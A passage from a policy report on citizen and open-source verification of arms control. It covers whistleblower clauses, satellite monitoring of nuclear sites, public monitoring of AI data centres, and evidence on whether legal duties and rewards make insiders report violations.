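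Sanctions are also less certain than Rotblat assumed. A government might refuse to join because it does not want its citizens telling foreigners about any military matter, so refusal would not prove that it wants a bomb. Other states may hesitate to impose sanctions even when the evidence is clear. George Perkovich and James Acton pointed out in Carnegie's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* that the Security Council was extremely reluctant to act against Iran after inspectors provided incontrovertible evidence of a breach.

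### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts wrote citizen reporting into the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that Costa Rica submitted to the UN in 1997. The group revised the text in 2007, and the UN circulated it with a *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives of Costa Rica and Malaysia* (2008). The two governments called the draft a work in progress and did not expect a real treaty to copy it exactly.

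Under Article VII, "Persons shall report any violations of this Convention to the Agency", which is the proposed inspectorate. This duty "takes precedence over any obligation not to disclose information" under national security laws or employment contracts, so it would remove two of the main legal reasons for insiders to keep quiet. The convention's obligations apply to companies as well as individuals, so a supplier that recognised a suspicious order would presumably have to report it too.

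The same article would bar member states from arresting, prosecuting or trying people for giving information about a suspected violation, and bar employers from discriminating against them. A person who lost a case at home because of a report could appeal to the Agency, whose decision would be final. Anyone whose safety was at risk would have a right to asylum in every other member state. As with Clark and Sohn's clause, a hostile government could still break these promises.

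People who had taken part in a violation could also come forward, and might escape punishment if they confessed before the Agency heard about it from another source. This would give members of a secret project a reason to report it before a colleague did.

The drafters put square brackets around wording that they had not all agreed on or that had alternatives. They bracketed a provision for paying people who supplied important information, an idea Rotblat had also hesitated over. They also bracketed the words "in good faith" in the ban on prosecution. Those words would stop the ban from protecting someone who knowingly made a false accusation, but a hostile prosecutor could use them to claim that an honest person had acted in bad faith.

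*Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015) uses Rotblat's term in its summary of the convention, listing "citizen reporting (societal verification)" among the checks. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted the convention's text as another UN working paper, the *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention*, but the nuclear-armed states have never negotiated on it.

### Would governments accept it?

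Societal verification drew some of the most varied and vigorous responses from reviewers of Perkovich and Acton's paper. They disagreed partly about whether it could work. Sceptics thought that the few people who knew about a secret programme in an autocracy would stay loyal or be too frightened to speak, and that whistleblowers needed a free press. Advocates replied that one informer was enough, and that encrypted websites could hide that person's identity and location. Both sides could cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed secret for a long time until an insider disclosed it.

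Perkovich and Acton also described a way to make reporting a routine part of work. Each year, directors of nuclear companies would sign a legal document certifying that nobody there had produced illicit equipment or material. Their employees would sign a promise to reveal any illicit work they learned of, or face prosecution. Signing every year would remind people of their duty, make it harder to claim ignorance later, and add to the legal trouble of anyone who had already signed a false statement.

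Whether governments would accept the idea was even more controversial. They would have to pass laws "expressly intended to rank above normal national loyalty", and their past behaviour suggests they would resist. When they negotiated the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, the United States, Russia, China and others refused to let the treaty explicitly authorise interviews as part of verification. Governments would have to accept much more with citizen reporting, because they can at least know who is giving an interview and when.

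The International Panel on Fissile Materials found a similar reluctance among some governments. They were glad to give inspectors information about countries they distrusted, but did not want to give private citizens the same power, because those citizens might reveal questionable activities at home. The panel did find one encouraging precedent in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, under which individuals and organisations can send the prosecutor information about crimes and the court must protect witnesses. However, the United States, Russia and China have not joined the court.

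The panel also used the political scientist Ronald Mitchell's comparison of ordinary nuclear inspections to a police patrol and reports from civil society to a fire alarm. Mitchell thought such reports could be useful only if people were able to detect suspicious activity and had more reason to report it than to keep quiet. The inspectorate would also need the resources and political authority to separate false alarms from true ones and act on them. A treaty clause can change people's incentives to report, but it cannot by itself give the inspectorate political support.

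In *Verification, Compliance, and Enforcement*, a reply to Perkovich and Acton, the arms control specialist Patricia Lewis complained that the nuclear debate was "stuck in the 1980s discussion of whistle-blowing". She pointed to projects such as Landmine Monitor, in which civil society groups had been tracking compliance with other treaties for more than a decade. These projects show that organisations outside government can do careful monitoring for years. But much of what they track is at least partly visible, such as minefields and the injuries they cause. A few warheads in a guarded bunker are harder for outsiders to detect, so an insider would still be hard to replace there.

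### The 2017 ban treaty

Rotblat's clause came closest to a real treaty in 2017, when about 130 states negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons at the UN. The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. In 2016, a UN working group had already listed citizen reporting among possible verification measures. The group probably took its list from the Model Convention's summary, which contains a closely similar one.

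Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, called for a "Rotblat clause" in the new treaty. The clause would require member states to pass laws obliging all citizens to report possible prohibited activities and protecting those who did. Mian and his colleagues thought such reports would be especially important for exposing weapons research and development. Princeton University submitted the proposal to the treaty conference in a working paper on 22 June.

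The negotiators did not adopt the proposal. Al-Sayed and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write it, say only that "it was not agreed". The public documents do not explain the decision either, but they contain some clues.

One is timing, since the first draft of the treaty had come out in May and the conference adopted the final text on 7 July, 15 days after the date of the Princeton paper. The proposal also seems to have lacked a government sponsor. The United Nations' list of documents from the talks places the Princeton paper among those from non-governmental organisations, and none of the official working papers has a title about citizen reporting.

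The most likely explanation is that the negotiators put off most decisions about verifying disarmament. Chile, Sweden and Uganda submitted a paper on the need for a verification mechanism. But Patton, Philippe and Mian (2019) explain in *Fit for Purpose* that the adopted treaty leaves the verification of disarmament to a "competent international authority or authorities" that its members must designate. In *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Perkovich criticised the treaty for avoiding questions such as what verification disarming states would require and who would enforce it. It would have been odd for the negotiators to settle whether citizens had a duty to report before deciding which body would receive the reports.

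There is no public sign that governments debated the duty and rejected it on principle, though they may have done so in private. Adopting it would not have tested Rotblat's idea very much, because none of the negotiating countries had nuclear weapons to hide.

### What grew up instead

Glaser and Mian returned to the subject with Sara Al-Sayed at a Princeton workshop in 2023 and identified a legal problem that Rotblat had not dealt with. People who document war crimes can draw on international criminal law and established standards for turning photographs and other data into evidence. Nuclear monitoring has no comparable body of law, so the workshop's organisers suggested looking for a legal basis for prosecuting any state that developed or kept nuclear weapons.

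They also found that the monitoring that had flourished since the 1990s differed from Rotblat's plan, in which citizens would hold their own governments to account. Most of the new non-governmental analysts work in the United States and Western Europe, and often study countries that their own governments already regard as a threat. An analyst in Washington who examines pictures of an Iranian site does not risk prison, as an Iranian engineer who reported on it would, but also lacks the engineer's knowledge.

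Al-Sayed and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring could increase mistrust between countries. Analysts choose a site because officials already suspect it. Their findings reach the press and lead to calls for an investigation, and the investigation raises further questions about the same country. Sites in the analysts' own countries may receive much less attention.

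## What can citizens verify with satellites, phones and social media?

After about 2010, arms control specialists began to use "societal verification" in a different sense from Rotblat's. Melman and Rotblat wanted people to tell an international authority what they knew. The newer proposals rely mostly on outsiders, who collect and interpret traces of an activity, such as satellite images, phone recordings and social media posts. Someone who posts a photograph may not know that it shows anything important. This approach avoids the main difficulty with the older proposals, which was that people had to inform on their own government. But outsiders can only find activities that leave traces they can obtain.

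### Gottemoeller's campaign

The best-known advocate of the new approach was Rose Gottemoeller, who was in charge of arms control at the US State Department. In late 2011 she publicly asked whether open information and social networks could help check compliance with treaties. She was concerned that future agreements would cover fewer and smaller objects, such as individual warheads.

Gottemoeller suggested that a country might invite its own citizens to prove its innocence by searching for hidden missiles with their phones, under international supervision. She also suggested detecting nuclear tests with phones and tablets, whose accelerometers sense movement. If one tablet shakes, someone has probably bumped it, but if hundreds shake within seconds of each other, the ground has probably moved, and the exact times show roughly where. Google has since made this work for earthquakes, and Android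 phones now detect hundreds a month. Phones would add less to the verification of a nuclear test ban, which already has its own seismic stations, and a government could choose a test site with few phones nearby.

Her favourite example was a 2009 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA moored ten red balloons in public places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found them in less than nine hours. It promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. Because the payments kept halving, no balloon could cost the team more than $4,000.

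Gottemoeller estimated that 2 million people took part. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) gives a figure of about 350,000, from DARPA's final report. The contest was an easy test because the balloons were more than two metres wide and visible from the road, and DARPA wanted people to find them. In the State Department's Tag Challenge, in March 2012, teams had to photograph five volunteers posing as suspects in five cities. The winning team found three.

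Nobody in either contest risked prison for giving the right answer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative contrasted them with the search for Osama bin Laden, in which nobody came forward for more than ten years despite a $50 million reward for information leading to him.

Gottemoeller acknowledged many of these problems. She warned that governments might manipulate the searches they organised, that citizens would need protection, and that phones might be no use for monitoring deep underground sites. She wanted public monitoring to add to existing methods, not replace them.

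### What the researchers proposed and tested

The physicists Stubbs and Drell (2013) defined the approach more precisely in *Public Domain Treaty Compliance Verification in the Digital Age*. They used the term "public technical means" for data that anyone can obtain and analyse, including commercial satellite images and readings from networked sensors. They excluded the work of government analysts, even when it uses the same data, because its conclusions are usually kept secret. With public technical means, a sceptic in another country can check both the data and the reasoning.

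The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, brought together a working group that included US officials and laboratory scientists. The group's definition of societal verification explicitly excluded asking citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". The group distinguished between observing what people already publish and mobilising them to collect new information, and between doing either with or without the monitored government's agreement. The table gives the group's examples.

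| | Without the government's agreement | With the government's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Observing** | Noticing that technical experts have changed what they publish | Detecting a nuclear test in routine environmental data |
| **Mobilising** | Asking people to look out for vehicles that transport nuclear weapons | Asking citizens to monitor enrichment plants or new buildings at nuclear sites |

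The group expected mobilisation to provide the most confidence if the government agreed to it. The group also wanted legal protection for insiders who took part, which brought whistleblowing back into the scheme. But a government would agree to this only if it already trusted the other parties, and the group admitted that countries with that much trust might not want strict checks.

The practical tests were small. Researchers studying social media posts about Indian missile tests accidentally collected many posts about cricket, because some of their search terms had two meanings. They noticed quickly once they had software to group the posts by subject. Other mistakes are harder to spot. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cited a study that concluded China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons, and attributed the error to a lack of people with the analytical skills and cultural knowledge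 to check the study's Chinese sources.

*New Media Solutions in Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (Lee and Zolotova, 2013), from the James Martin Center, a research institute in California, describes an experiment with Twitter during a 2013 meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Messages about the meeting could have reached 1.4 million users, but only 229 people sent any, and almost all of them were already connected to arms control. The experiment tested publicity, and it gives little reason to expect many people to volunteer.

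Their study of Russian elections in 2011 and 2012 is more encouraging. Observers kept copies of the results from individual polling stations, and volunteers compared them with the official figures to see where someone had changed the numbers. This method could work for arms control when a government must publish a declaration and outsiders have an independent record to check it against. But the Russian results stood despite the evidence of fraud, and the method wouldn't work for a secret laboratory, which would publish no figures to compare.

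Lee and Zolotova concluded that fully anonymous reporting online was almost impossible. Syrian interrogators confronted one dissident with more than 1,000 pages of his encrypted Skype conversations, which they had obtained by infecting his computer.

### Natanz and the Chinese silo fields

Outside analysts have nevertheless made some important discoveries. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz, which the group described as a plant for making reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, then obtained commercial satellite images of the site. It published them in December and identified the site as a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, a process that can produce material for bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003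 and saw the centrifuges. *Crowd-Sourcing the Treaty Verification Problem* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government, considered Natanz an important early success for public monitoring.

It was only partly a success for outsiders, because the opposition group had told them where to look. The analysts corrected the group's account of what the plant was for.

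In 2021 analysts made an equally important discovery, three Chinese missile silo fields, without a tip of this kind. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with the James Martin Center, knew that China had built some missile silos under large dome-shaped shelters at a training area. He searched commercial images of China's northern deserts for similar structures and found about 120 almost identical construction sites near Yumen, in Gansu province, arranged in a grid roughly three kilometres apart. The *Washington Post* published the discovery on 30 June. Four weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, and another analyst found a third in August. In November the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military confirmed that China was building at least three silo fields.

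The discovery gave the public and other governments independent evidence of a huge change in China's nuclear forces. The US government probably learned little from it, since US Strategic Command responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The discovery did not reveal a treaty violation, because no agreement limits how many silos China can build.

It also depended on good timing. Eveleth had an easier target than the hidden launch sites in Melman's study, because the builders were still using the shelters and more than a hundred of them stood in open desert. Satellite images could not show how many of the finished silos would contain missiles.

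### Who controls the pictures?

What an analyst can see depends partly on how detailed the images are. A B-52 bomber is about 56 metres wide. In images from the first Landsat satellite, launched in 1972, each pixel covered an area 80 metres across, so the bomber would have been smaller than one pixel. At a resolution of 10 metres it is five or six pixels wide, and at 50 centimetres, which was available commercially by 2014, it is more than 100 pixels wide.

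Most of the sharpest images come from private companies. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, these companies usually vet their customers, and governments are often their largest buyers. Companies and governments therefore have some control over what independent analysts can see. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's wartime access to commercial images that it had been providing through an official system. If a government can cut off an ally, it could also make images harder for a research group to get.

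However, no single government controls every supplier. Companies in several countries sell images, and the European Union gives away pictures with a resolution of 10 metres, which can reveal a new silo field but not identify the trucks visiting it. Nearly every nuclear-armed state is also increasingly shielding parts of its programme from scrutiny, according to FAS's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*, even as the tools for studying these programmes become cheaper.

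### Whose violations do they look for?

The organisers of the 2023 Princeton workshop pointed out that most of these groups are Western and tend to study their own governments' rivals. Al-Sayed (2022) argues in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* that some prominent projects have let states use them to support American and Western dominance, and that these projects do little to reduce nuclear danger. The silo fields are a fair example, since American officials could cite an independent discovery as evidence for their own warnings about China.

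The silos are real, even if Western analysts study China more closely than the United States. That imbalance would mean we know more about Chinese violations than American ones. These analysts do sometimes examine their own side. The unfounded claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion led many of them to check what the American and British governments said. In November 2026 FAS published satellite images of continuing construction at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England, and asked whether American nuclear weapons were already there.

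Al-Sayed's criticism is harder to answer when the people being recruited live elsewhere. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim discussed how people in developing countries might respond. Rajagopalan, writing from India, thought that many saw arms control as an instrument of Western domination, and that it might be irresponsible to encourage people to take part where officials would treat them as a security threat. Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, from Malaysia, was more hopeful about engineers whose firms could face heavy penalties for exporting weapons parts, because they would have a practical reason to notice suspicious orders, whatever they thought of the nuclear powers.

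Governments could also reduce the imbalance by making voluntary commitments and letting others check them with public data and commercial satellites. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this "demonstrative verification". It could build trust between governments that cannot agree on a treaty. But a state would presumably show only what it was happy for others to see.

Independent analysts have less power than governments, but they can still do harm by wrongly accusing a country. The Stanley Center (2022) identified independent analysts' lack of accountability as one of the main ethical differences between their work and government intelligence.

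### Fabricated evidence

A government accused of cheating might try to discredit public monitoring by flooding it with false evidence. Kerr, in *Arms Control in Today’s (Dis)Information Environment*, notes that such deception is not new. The Soviet Union disguised its biological weapons programme as medical research and arranged misleading tours for foreign inspectors. Digital tools have made deception much easier, and Kerr also worries that attackers could tamper with the data analysts rely on.

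Generative AI has made this worse. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's fact-checkers found that three fake videos had together been viewed more than 100 million times. A widely shared fake image of an American-made fighter jet shot down in Iran showed people as large as the vehicles beside them. Image generators have improved since then, so analysts cannot count on such obvious mistakes. Fakes also give governments an excuse to dismiss real evidence.

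JASON's main remedy was to confirm every finding with at least two independent sources, so a thousand accounts repeating the same post would not be enough. This works well for large structures. Anyone who doubted the silo fields could buy an image from another company or check older images to follow the construction month by month. Someone would have to tamper with several companies' archives to fake the site convincingly.

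A phone video from inside a laboratory is much harder to verify this way, because it may be the only one. Kerr suggests that social media platforms could require posts to carry a verifiable digital signature. A satellite company could easily sign its images, but a signature that linked a video to a particular phone might also identify the employee who filmed it. A genuine signature also could not rule out that the scene was staged.

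### What outsiders can see of AI

Hardware is the natural starting point for public monitoring of AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide because they cover huge sites, need new power lines or generators, and produce so much heat that much of their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors.

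In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing a database of large AI data centres, starting with 13 sites in the United States. Its researchers use satellite images, building permits and company announcements. They use the number and size of a site's cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, then its power capacity, and then how many chips it could run. They can also follow construction and predict when a building will be ready.

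Residents and campaigners can sometimes check whether a data centre's equipment is running. In early 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, took aerial photographs of a Memphis data centre run by Elon Musk's company xAI and counted 35 gas turbines. The company had applied for a permit for 15, and the city's mayor said that only 15 were on. The group's second flight, with a thermal camera, showed heat coming from 33 of them. The dispute was about air pollution, but a similar flight could test a company's claim that it had shut down a data centre under an AI agreement. Such a flight would be much harder to arrange where the state controls the airspace and could arrest the photographer.

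Smaller projects would be far less conspicuous. An advanced AI chip common in 2025 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A hundred thousand of them would need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, but a thousand would need only 1.4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings use. As Scher pointed out, a research project may need relatively few chips.

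Records of chip purchases could help find some of these projects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists customs data as a possible method, alongside remote sensing and energy monitoring. But customs data is unreliable for smuggled chips. When the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, it relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals.

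Hiring also shows up in job advertisements and changes to professional profiles. An unusual number of specialists moving to an obscure company might justify a closer look. Missing publications would be a weaker clue than they were for nuclear physics in 1942, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

None of these methods shows what a data centre's computers are being used for. The same chips, drawing about the same amount of power, can run a permitted chatbot in the morning and a forbidden training experiment in the afternoon. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need access to the computers or their records, or a report from someone who knew about the experiment.

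## Would people report, and does a legal duty make them likelier to?

An insider can expose work that no satellite would reveal, but only if they are willing to report it. The earliest evidence on whether people would report comes from a poll that William Evan, a Columbia University sociologist, organised for Melman's study in March 1958. Pollsters interviewed 3,629 people face to face in six countries.

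They asked three questions. Did people favour a worldwide organisation that would use regular inspections to make sure no nation made nuclear weapons or missiles? If it existed, should every person have a duty to report secret attempts to make them? And would they report to the organisation's office in their country if they knew that someone there was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons?

| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspection | Favoured a duty to report | Would report |
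|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal. It did in four of the countries, but in the United States it rose, so at least one American in ten would have reported a violation despite not favouring inspection. Respondents' comments suggest a reason, since opponents of inspection often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while people who would report tended to say that citizens should obey the law. This is some evidence that a legal duty could influence people who disliked the treaty itself, although the law was hypothetical.

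To check what the questions measured, Evan also put them to two groups in New York that he expected to disagree. These were 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons, and 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. Of the Federation members, 97 per cent favoured inspection, 78 per cent favoured a legal duty to report and 84 per cent said they would report. The corresponding figures for the Legion members were 53, 59 and 59 per cent.

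Even in a group Evan had chosen for its nationalism, most people said they would report. He suspected that many were thinking about peace or obeying the law rather than putting mankind before their country. If so, a reporting system might not need everyone to adopt Rotblat's "loyalty to mankind". But Evan picked these groups himself and they were small, so the results can't be generalized to all scientists or veterans.

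The poll probably overstates how many people would report their own government. Its third question asked about "someone" in the country, and Portnoy doubted that every respondent took this to include the government or a person acting for it. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang building a bomb could say yes without thinking of any conflict with the authorities. The question also didn't mention that people who report might lose their jobs or go to prison.

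Evan himself warned that people may not hold strong opinions about an unfamiliar proposal. Melman replied that the system would have massive support even if only half of those who favoured it acted on that view. But the general public's answers are a poor guide to what the staff of a secret project would do. A government would choose those staff partly for their loyalty, and they would have much more to lose than a person answering a pollster.

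Willingness may also change with events. In all six countries, people more worried about nuclear war were more likely to say they would report. Evan therefore thought that rising fear would strengthen support for the system, unless it made people want stronger armed forces.

Galtung's 1964 survey of Norwegians had a similar result. According to Portnoy, an overwhelming percentage favoured inspection by the people and were willing to take part. But Norway had no nuclear weapons, so few of them can have been thinking of a particular Norwegian project.

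### Were scientists more willing than other people?

Evan found that 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 per cent of other respondents. He thought they might understand nuclear weapons better, and that scientific work might encourage loyalties across borders. Later advocates of citizen reporting took up the result because scientists and engineers are also the most likely to recognise a secret weapons project.

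The result comes from only 51 people, about 43 of whom said yes. The margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. The bigger problem is that Evan pooled the scientists and engineers from all six countries without saying how many came from each. Willingness to report varied from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan, so the result depends heavily on where the 51 people lived.

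If all 51 scientists had been American, we would expect 41 of them to say yes, based on the national figure of 80 per cent, and 43 did. Evan also found that 83 per cent of Americans in non-manual jobs would report, which is almost exactly the scientists' figure. Japan may also have supplied more than its share of the scientists, because 43 per cent of the Japanese sample had been to college. If most of the 51 had been British, though, their willingness to report would have been remarkable.

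So the poll gives little reason to think that scientists were less willing than other educated people, but it does not show that they were more willing. It also does not measure the willingness of scientists who had chosen to work on weapons. Few of the 51 are likely to have done so, and those who had might have answered differently.

### Thirty people who did report

Studies of whistleblowers examine what people did rather than what they said they would do, though they mostly concern companies and government agencies that broke domestic rules. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and about three-quarters took place in the United States. Many results are ranges because some facts were missing.

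At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these were mid-level employees or executives. Their average age was 45, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. Between 20 and 33 per cent had taken part in the wrongdoing. These findings are broadly encouraging for a treaty, because similar people would also hold responsible positions in a secret research project.

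Less encouragingly, exactly half of them first told someone inside their organisation, though at least 83 per cent had gone to an outside body by their final report. Telling a manager first can be sensible in a company, but in a secret government project it could give the security services time to silence the person before the inspectorate heard anything.

Reports also took time. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but wrongdoing that was continuing and had a known end typically lasted about three years. By comparison, the violators in Melman's example hoped to finish a whole missile force in two years.

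Only four of the 30 whistleblowers tried to remain anonymous, and two of those later had their identities exposed. Beri and Baker think the true proportion of anonymous whistleblowers is higher, because named whistleblowers make better news stories and are more likely to appear on lists of famous cases. They also suspect that stress led some people to neglect their safety.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped the careers of 17 to 30 per cent.

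At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seem to have had some moral motive. Money played a part in 27 per cent of cases and a grudge in at least a third. Beri and Baker checked the whistleblowers' accounts against other evidence, because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as altruistic.

We can't estimate from any of these figures how likely an insider is to report, because the sample consists of people who became well known for speaking up. It leaves out nearly everyone who stayed silent or wasn't believed, and each whistleblower in it may have had dozens of colleagues who knew and said nothing.

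### What a legal duty adds

The best evidence on how a legal duty affects reporting comes from child protection, where many governments have made it an offence not to report suspected abuse. The setting is very different from arms control, but it shows what happens when the law requires people to report instead of leaving the choice to them.

In 2009, Western Australia introduced a legal duty for doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. The legal scholar Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the three years before the law with the four years after it. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448. The number of cases investigators confirmed roughly doubled, from 160 a year to 327.

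So the duty seems to have uncovered many cases that professionals had previously not reported. It also created a lot more work, with about eleven additional reports for each additional confirmed case, and the share of reports that led to a confirmed case fell from 24 per cent to 13 per cent. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the threat of punishment from that of the training and publicity that came with the law, although a treaty would need training and publicity too.

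A duty on the whole population looks less useful. Every American state requires certain professionals to report child abuse, and about a third of the states extend the duty to all adults. Grace Ho and colleagues compared the two groups of states using figures from 2013. States with a universal duty did not have higher rates of reported or confirmed physical abuse. Reports in those states were less likely to be confirmed, mainly because of reports from people who did not work with children. The two groups of states may also differ in other ways that affect these rates.

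This is a problem for Melman and Rotblat's proposal that the duty cover every citizen. A treaty might produce more useful reports if it placed the duty on people likely to recognise a violation, such as engineers, laboratory managers and the accountants who approve their purchases. The inspectorate could train them and tell them exactly what to look for. Other citizens could still have a right to report.

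Laboratory experiments suggest that requiring people to make a statement could also strengthen a duty to report. In one production task, researchers required some participants to report their own accidents and let others choose. Participants' dislike of lying was stronger than their willingness to volunteer information. This supports George Perkovich and James Acton's proposal that nuclear employees sign a statement every year denying knowledge of any violation. An engineer who knows of a violation could otherwise stay silent and avoid thinking about it for years, but having to sign would force the engineer to report it or lie.

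The comparison with child abuse is weak because a state cheating on a treaty would not enforce a duty to report it. A state that requires teachers to report abuse wants the reports, investigates them and usually has no reason to hide the crime. A cheating state wants to keep its breach secret, which is why Portnoy expected most people there to stay silent whatever the law required.

### Does money help?

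Rewards can compensate people for damage to their careers, but they can also make reporting feel like betraying a colleague for money. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 American employees to compare rewards with legal protection, a duty to report and penalties for staying silent. They found that in some cases offering money led to less reporting, an effect psychologists call crowding out. Someone who would have reported fraud because it was wrong may hesitate if they would seem to be doing it for the money.

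These employees were only describing what they would do. A field experiment in Afghanistan measured what people did, by asking 2,040 employees of the education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. When the employees knew that absent colleagues could be punished, 15 per cent reported someone without payment, but only 10 per cent did when offered money. When they were guaranteed that nobody would pass the reports to the government, the offer of money raised reporting from 6 to 12 per cent. People seem to have objected to being paid only when their reports could harm a colleague.

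Other evidence favours rewards. Under the False Claims Act, an American law, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A study of more than 5,000 of these lawsuits found that stronger financial incentives led to more cases and a higher settlement rate. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards generally increase reporting, though results on crowding out were mixed.

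The size of the reward may explain some of the disagreement. A few dollars for naming an absent colleague can seem insulting, while a few million may let an engineer leave an industry that will never employ them again. But *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes work by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan suggesting that very large rewards can reduce whistleblowing, while very small ones fail to encourage it.

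The largest working example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers a share of penalties only when these exceed $1 million. In the 2023 fiscal year it received more than 18,000 tips and paid out nearly $600 million. In 2024 it received about 24,980 tips, over half of them from two people, and paid roughly $255 million to 47 people, an average of more than $5 million each.

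The figure of 47 doesn't measure how many of the 24,980 tips were useful, because most awards relate to information from earlier years and many useful tips lead to smaller penalties or none. Still, anyone thinking of reporting should expect a small chance of a very large payment. An engineer who expects whistleblowing to cost $2 million in lost earnings, and who sees a one in ten chance of an award, would need that award to be $20 million to break even on average. For most people, a promise to cover proven losses would be a better offer than a small chance of a large award.

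The commission's figures also can't isolate the effect of money, because the programme combines rewards with legal protection against retaliation, as Temple Law's *Are Corporations the New Whistleblowers?* explains. The programme gives whistleblowers a share of the fines paid by companies that break the law. A government that breaks a treaty might never pay anything, so the inspectorate would need its own fund for rewards, which Szilard's plan for $1 million rewards lacked.

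Beri and Baker point out that a reward should always be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, two people could agree that one would break the law and the other would report it, and then share the profit. If a treaty body paid large rewards for exposing minor breaches that carried no fine, it could encourage people to stage them.

### Ship crews and the MARPOL treaty

The closest precedent for paying people to expose treaty violations comes from shipping. MARPOL, an international convention agreed in the 1970s, limits the oil and other pollutants that ships may discharge. By 2018 its 156 member states accounted for more than 99 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage. Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship. The crew must either clean it with a separator before pumping it overboard or store it until they reach port, and they must record what they do with it.

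Cleaning the water costs money, so some engineers connect a "magic pipe" that carries the waste around the separator and into the sea. They can remove the pipe before inspectors arrive and invent entries in the record book. An inspector may see nothing wrong, but several of the engine-room crew will usually know.

The United States enforces MARPOL through its Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which allows a court to give up to half of a fine to people whose information leads to a conviction. Prosecutors often cannot charge a foreign ship with dumping oil in international waters, but they can charge it with bringing a false record book into an American port. A crew member's photograph of a "magic pipe", which bypasses the ship's pollution controls, can be enough to start a case because it suggests the record book is false.

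The payments can equal many years of a sailor's wages. In December 2006 the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group agreed to pay $37 million in penalties, and in 2007 a court awarded $437,500 each to 12 crew members. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess*, a cruise ship, found a magic pipe, left the ship in England and told the British authorities, who passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty in 2016 and paid $40 million. The engineer received about $1 million.

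These cases show that a treaty can benefit from insiders who report to a foreign government, and that one country's law can reward workers from many others. They also show the limits of a legal duty to report. MARPOL requires a ship's captain to report certain discharges, but a captain who ordered an illegal one is unlikely to do so. Junior crew members have had more reason to report, because American law gives them a share of the fine.

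Rewards have not ended the practice, though. Research published in 2019 estimated that ships dump oily water in European seas up to 3,000 times a year. American courts handle only a tiny fraction of the world's cases, and the reward comes from American law. MARPOL does not require other members to offer one.

Reporting is also unusually easy for a ship's crew. The ship eventually enters a foreign port, where a sailor can talk to officials whom the shipping company does not control. Those officials can board the ship, compare the pipes with the records and hold the company to account. The staff of a secret laboratory would rarely get such an opportunity, and their government could refuse to let them travel.

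### What protection can do

Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, though all of them eventually reported. It presumably stopped many others from reporting. Shipman (2015) describes a study by researchers at North Carolina State and Bucknell universities in which strong, reliable policies against retaliation encouraged employees to report wrongdoing within their company. Money did not necessarily have the same effect, at least not immediately.

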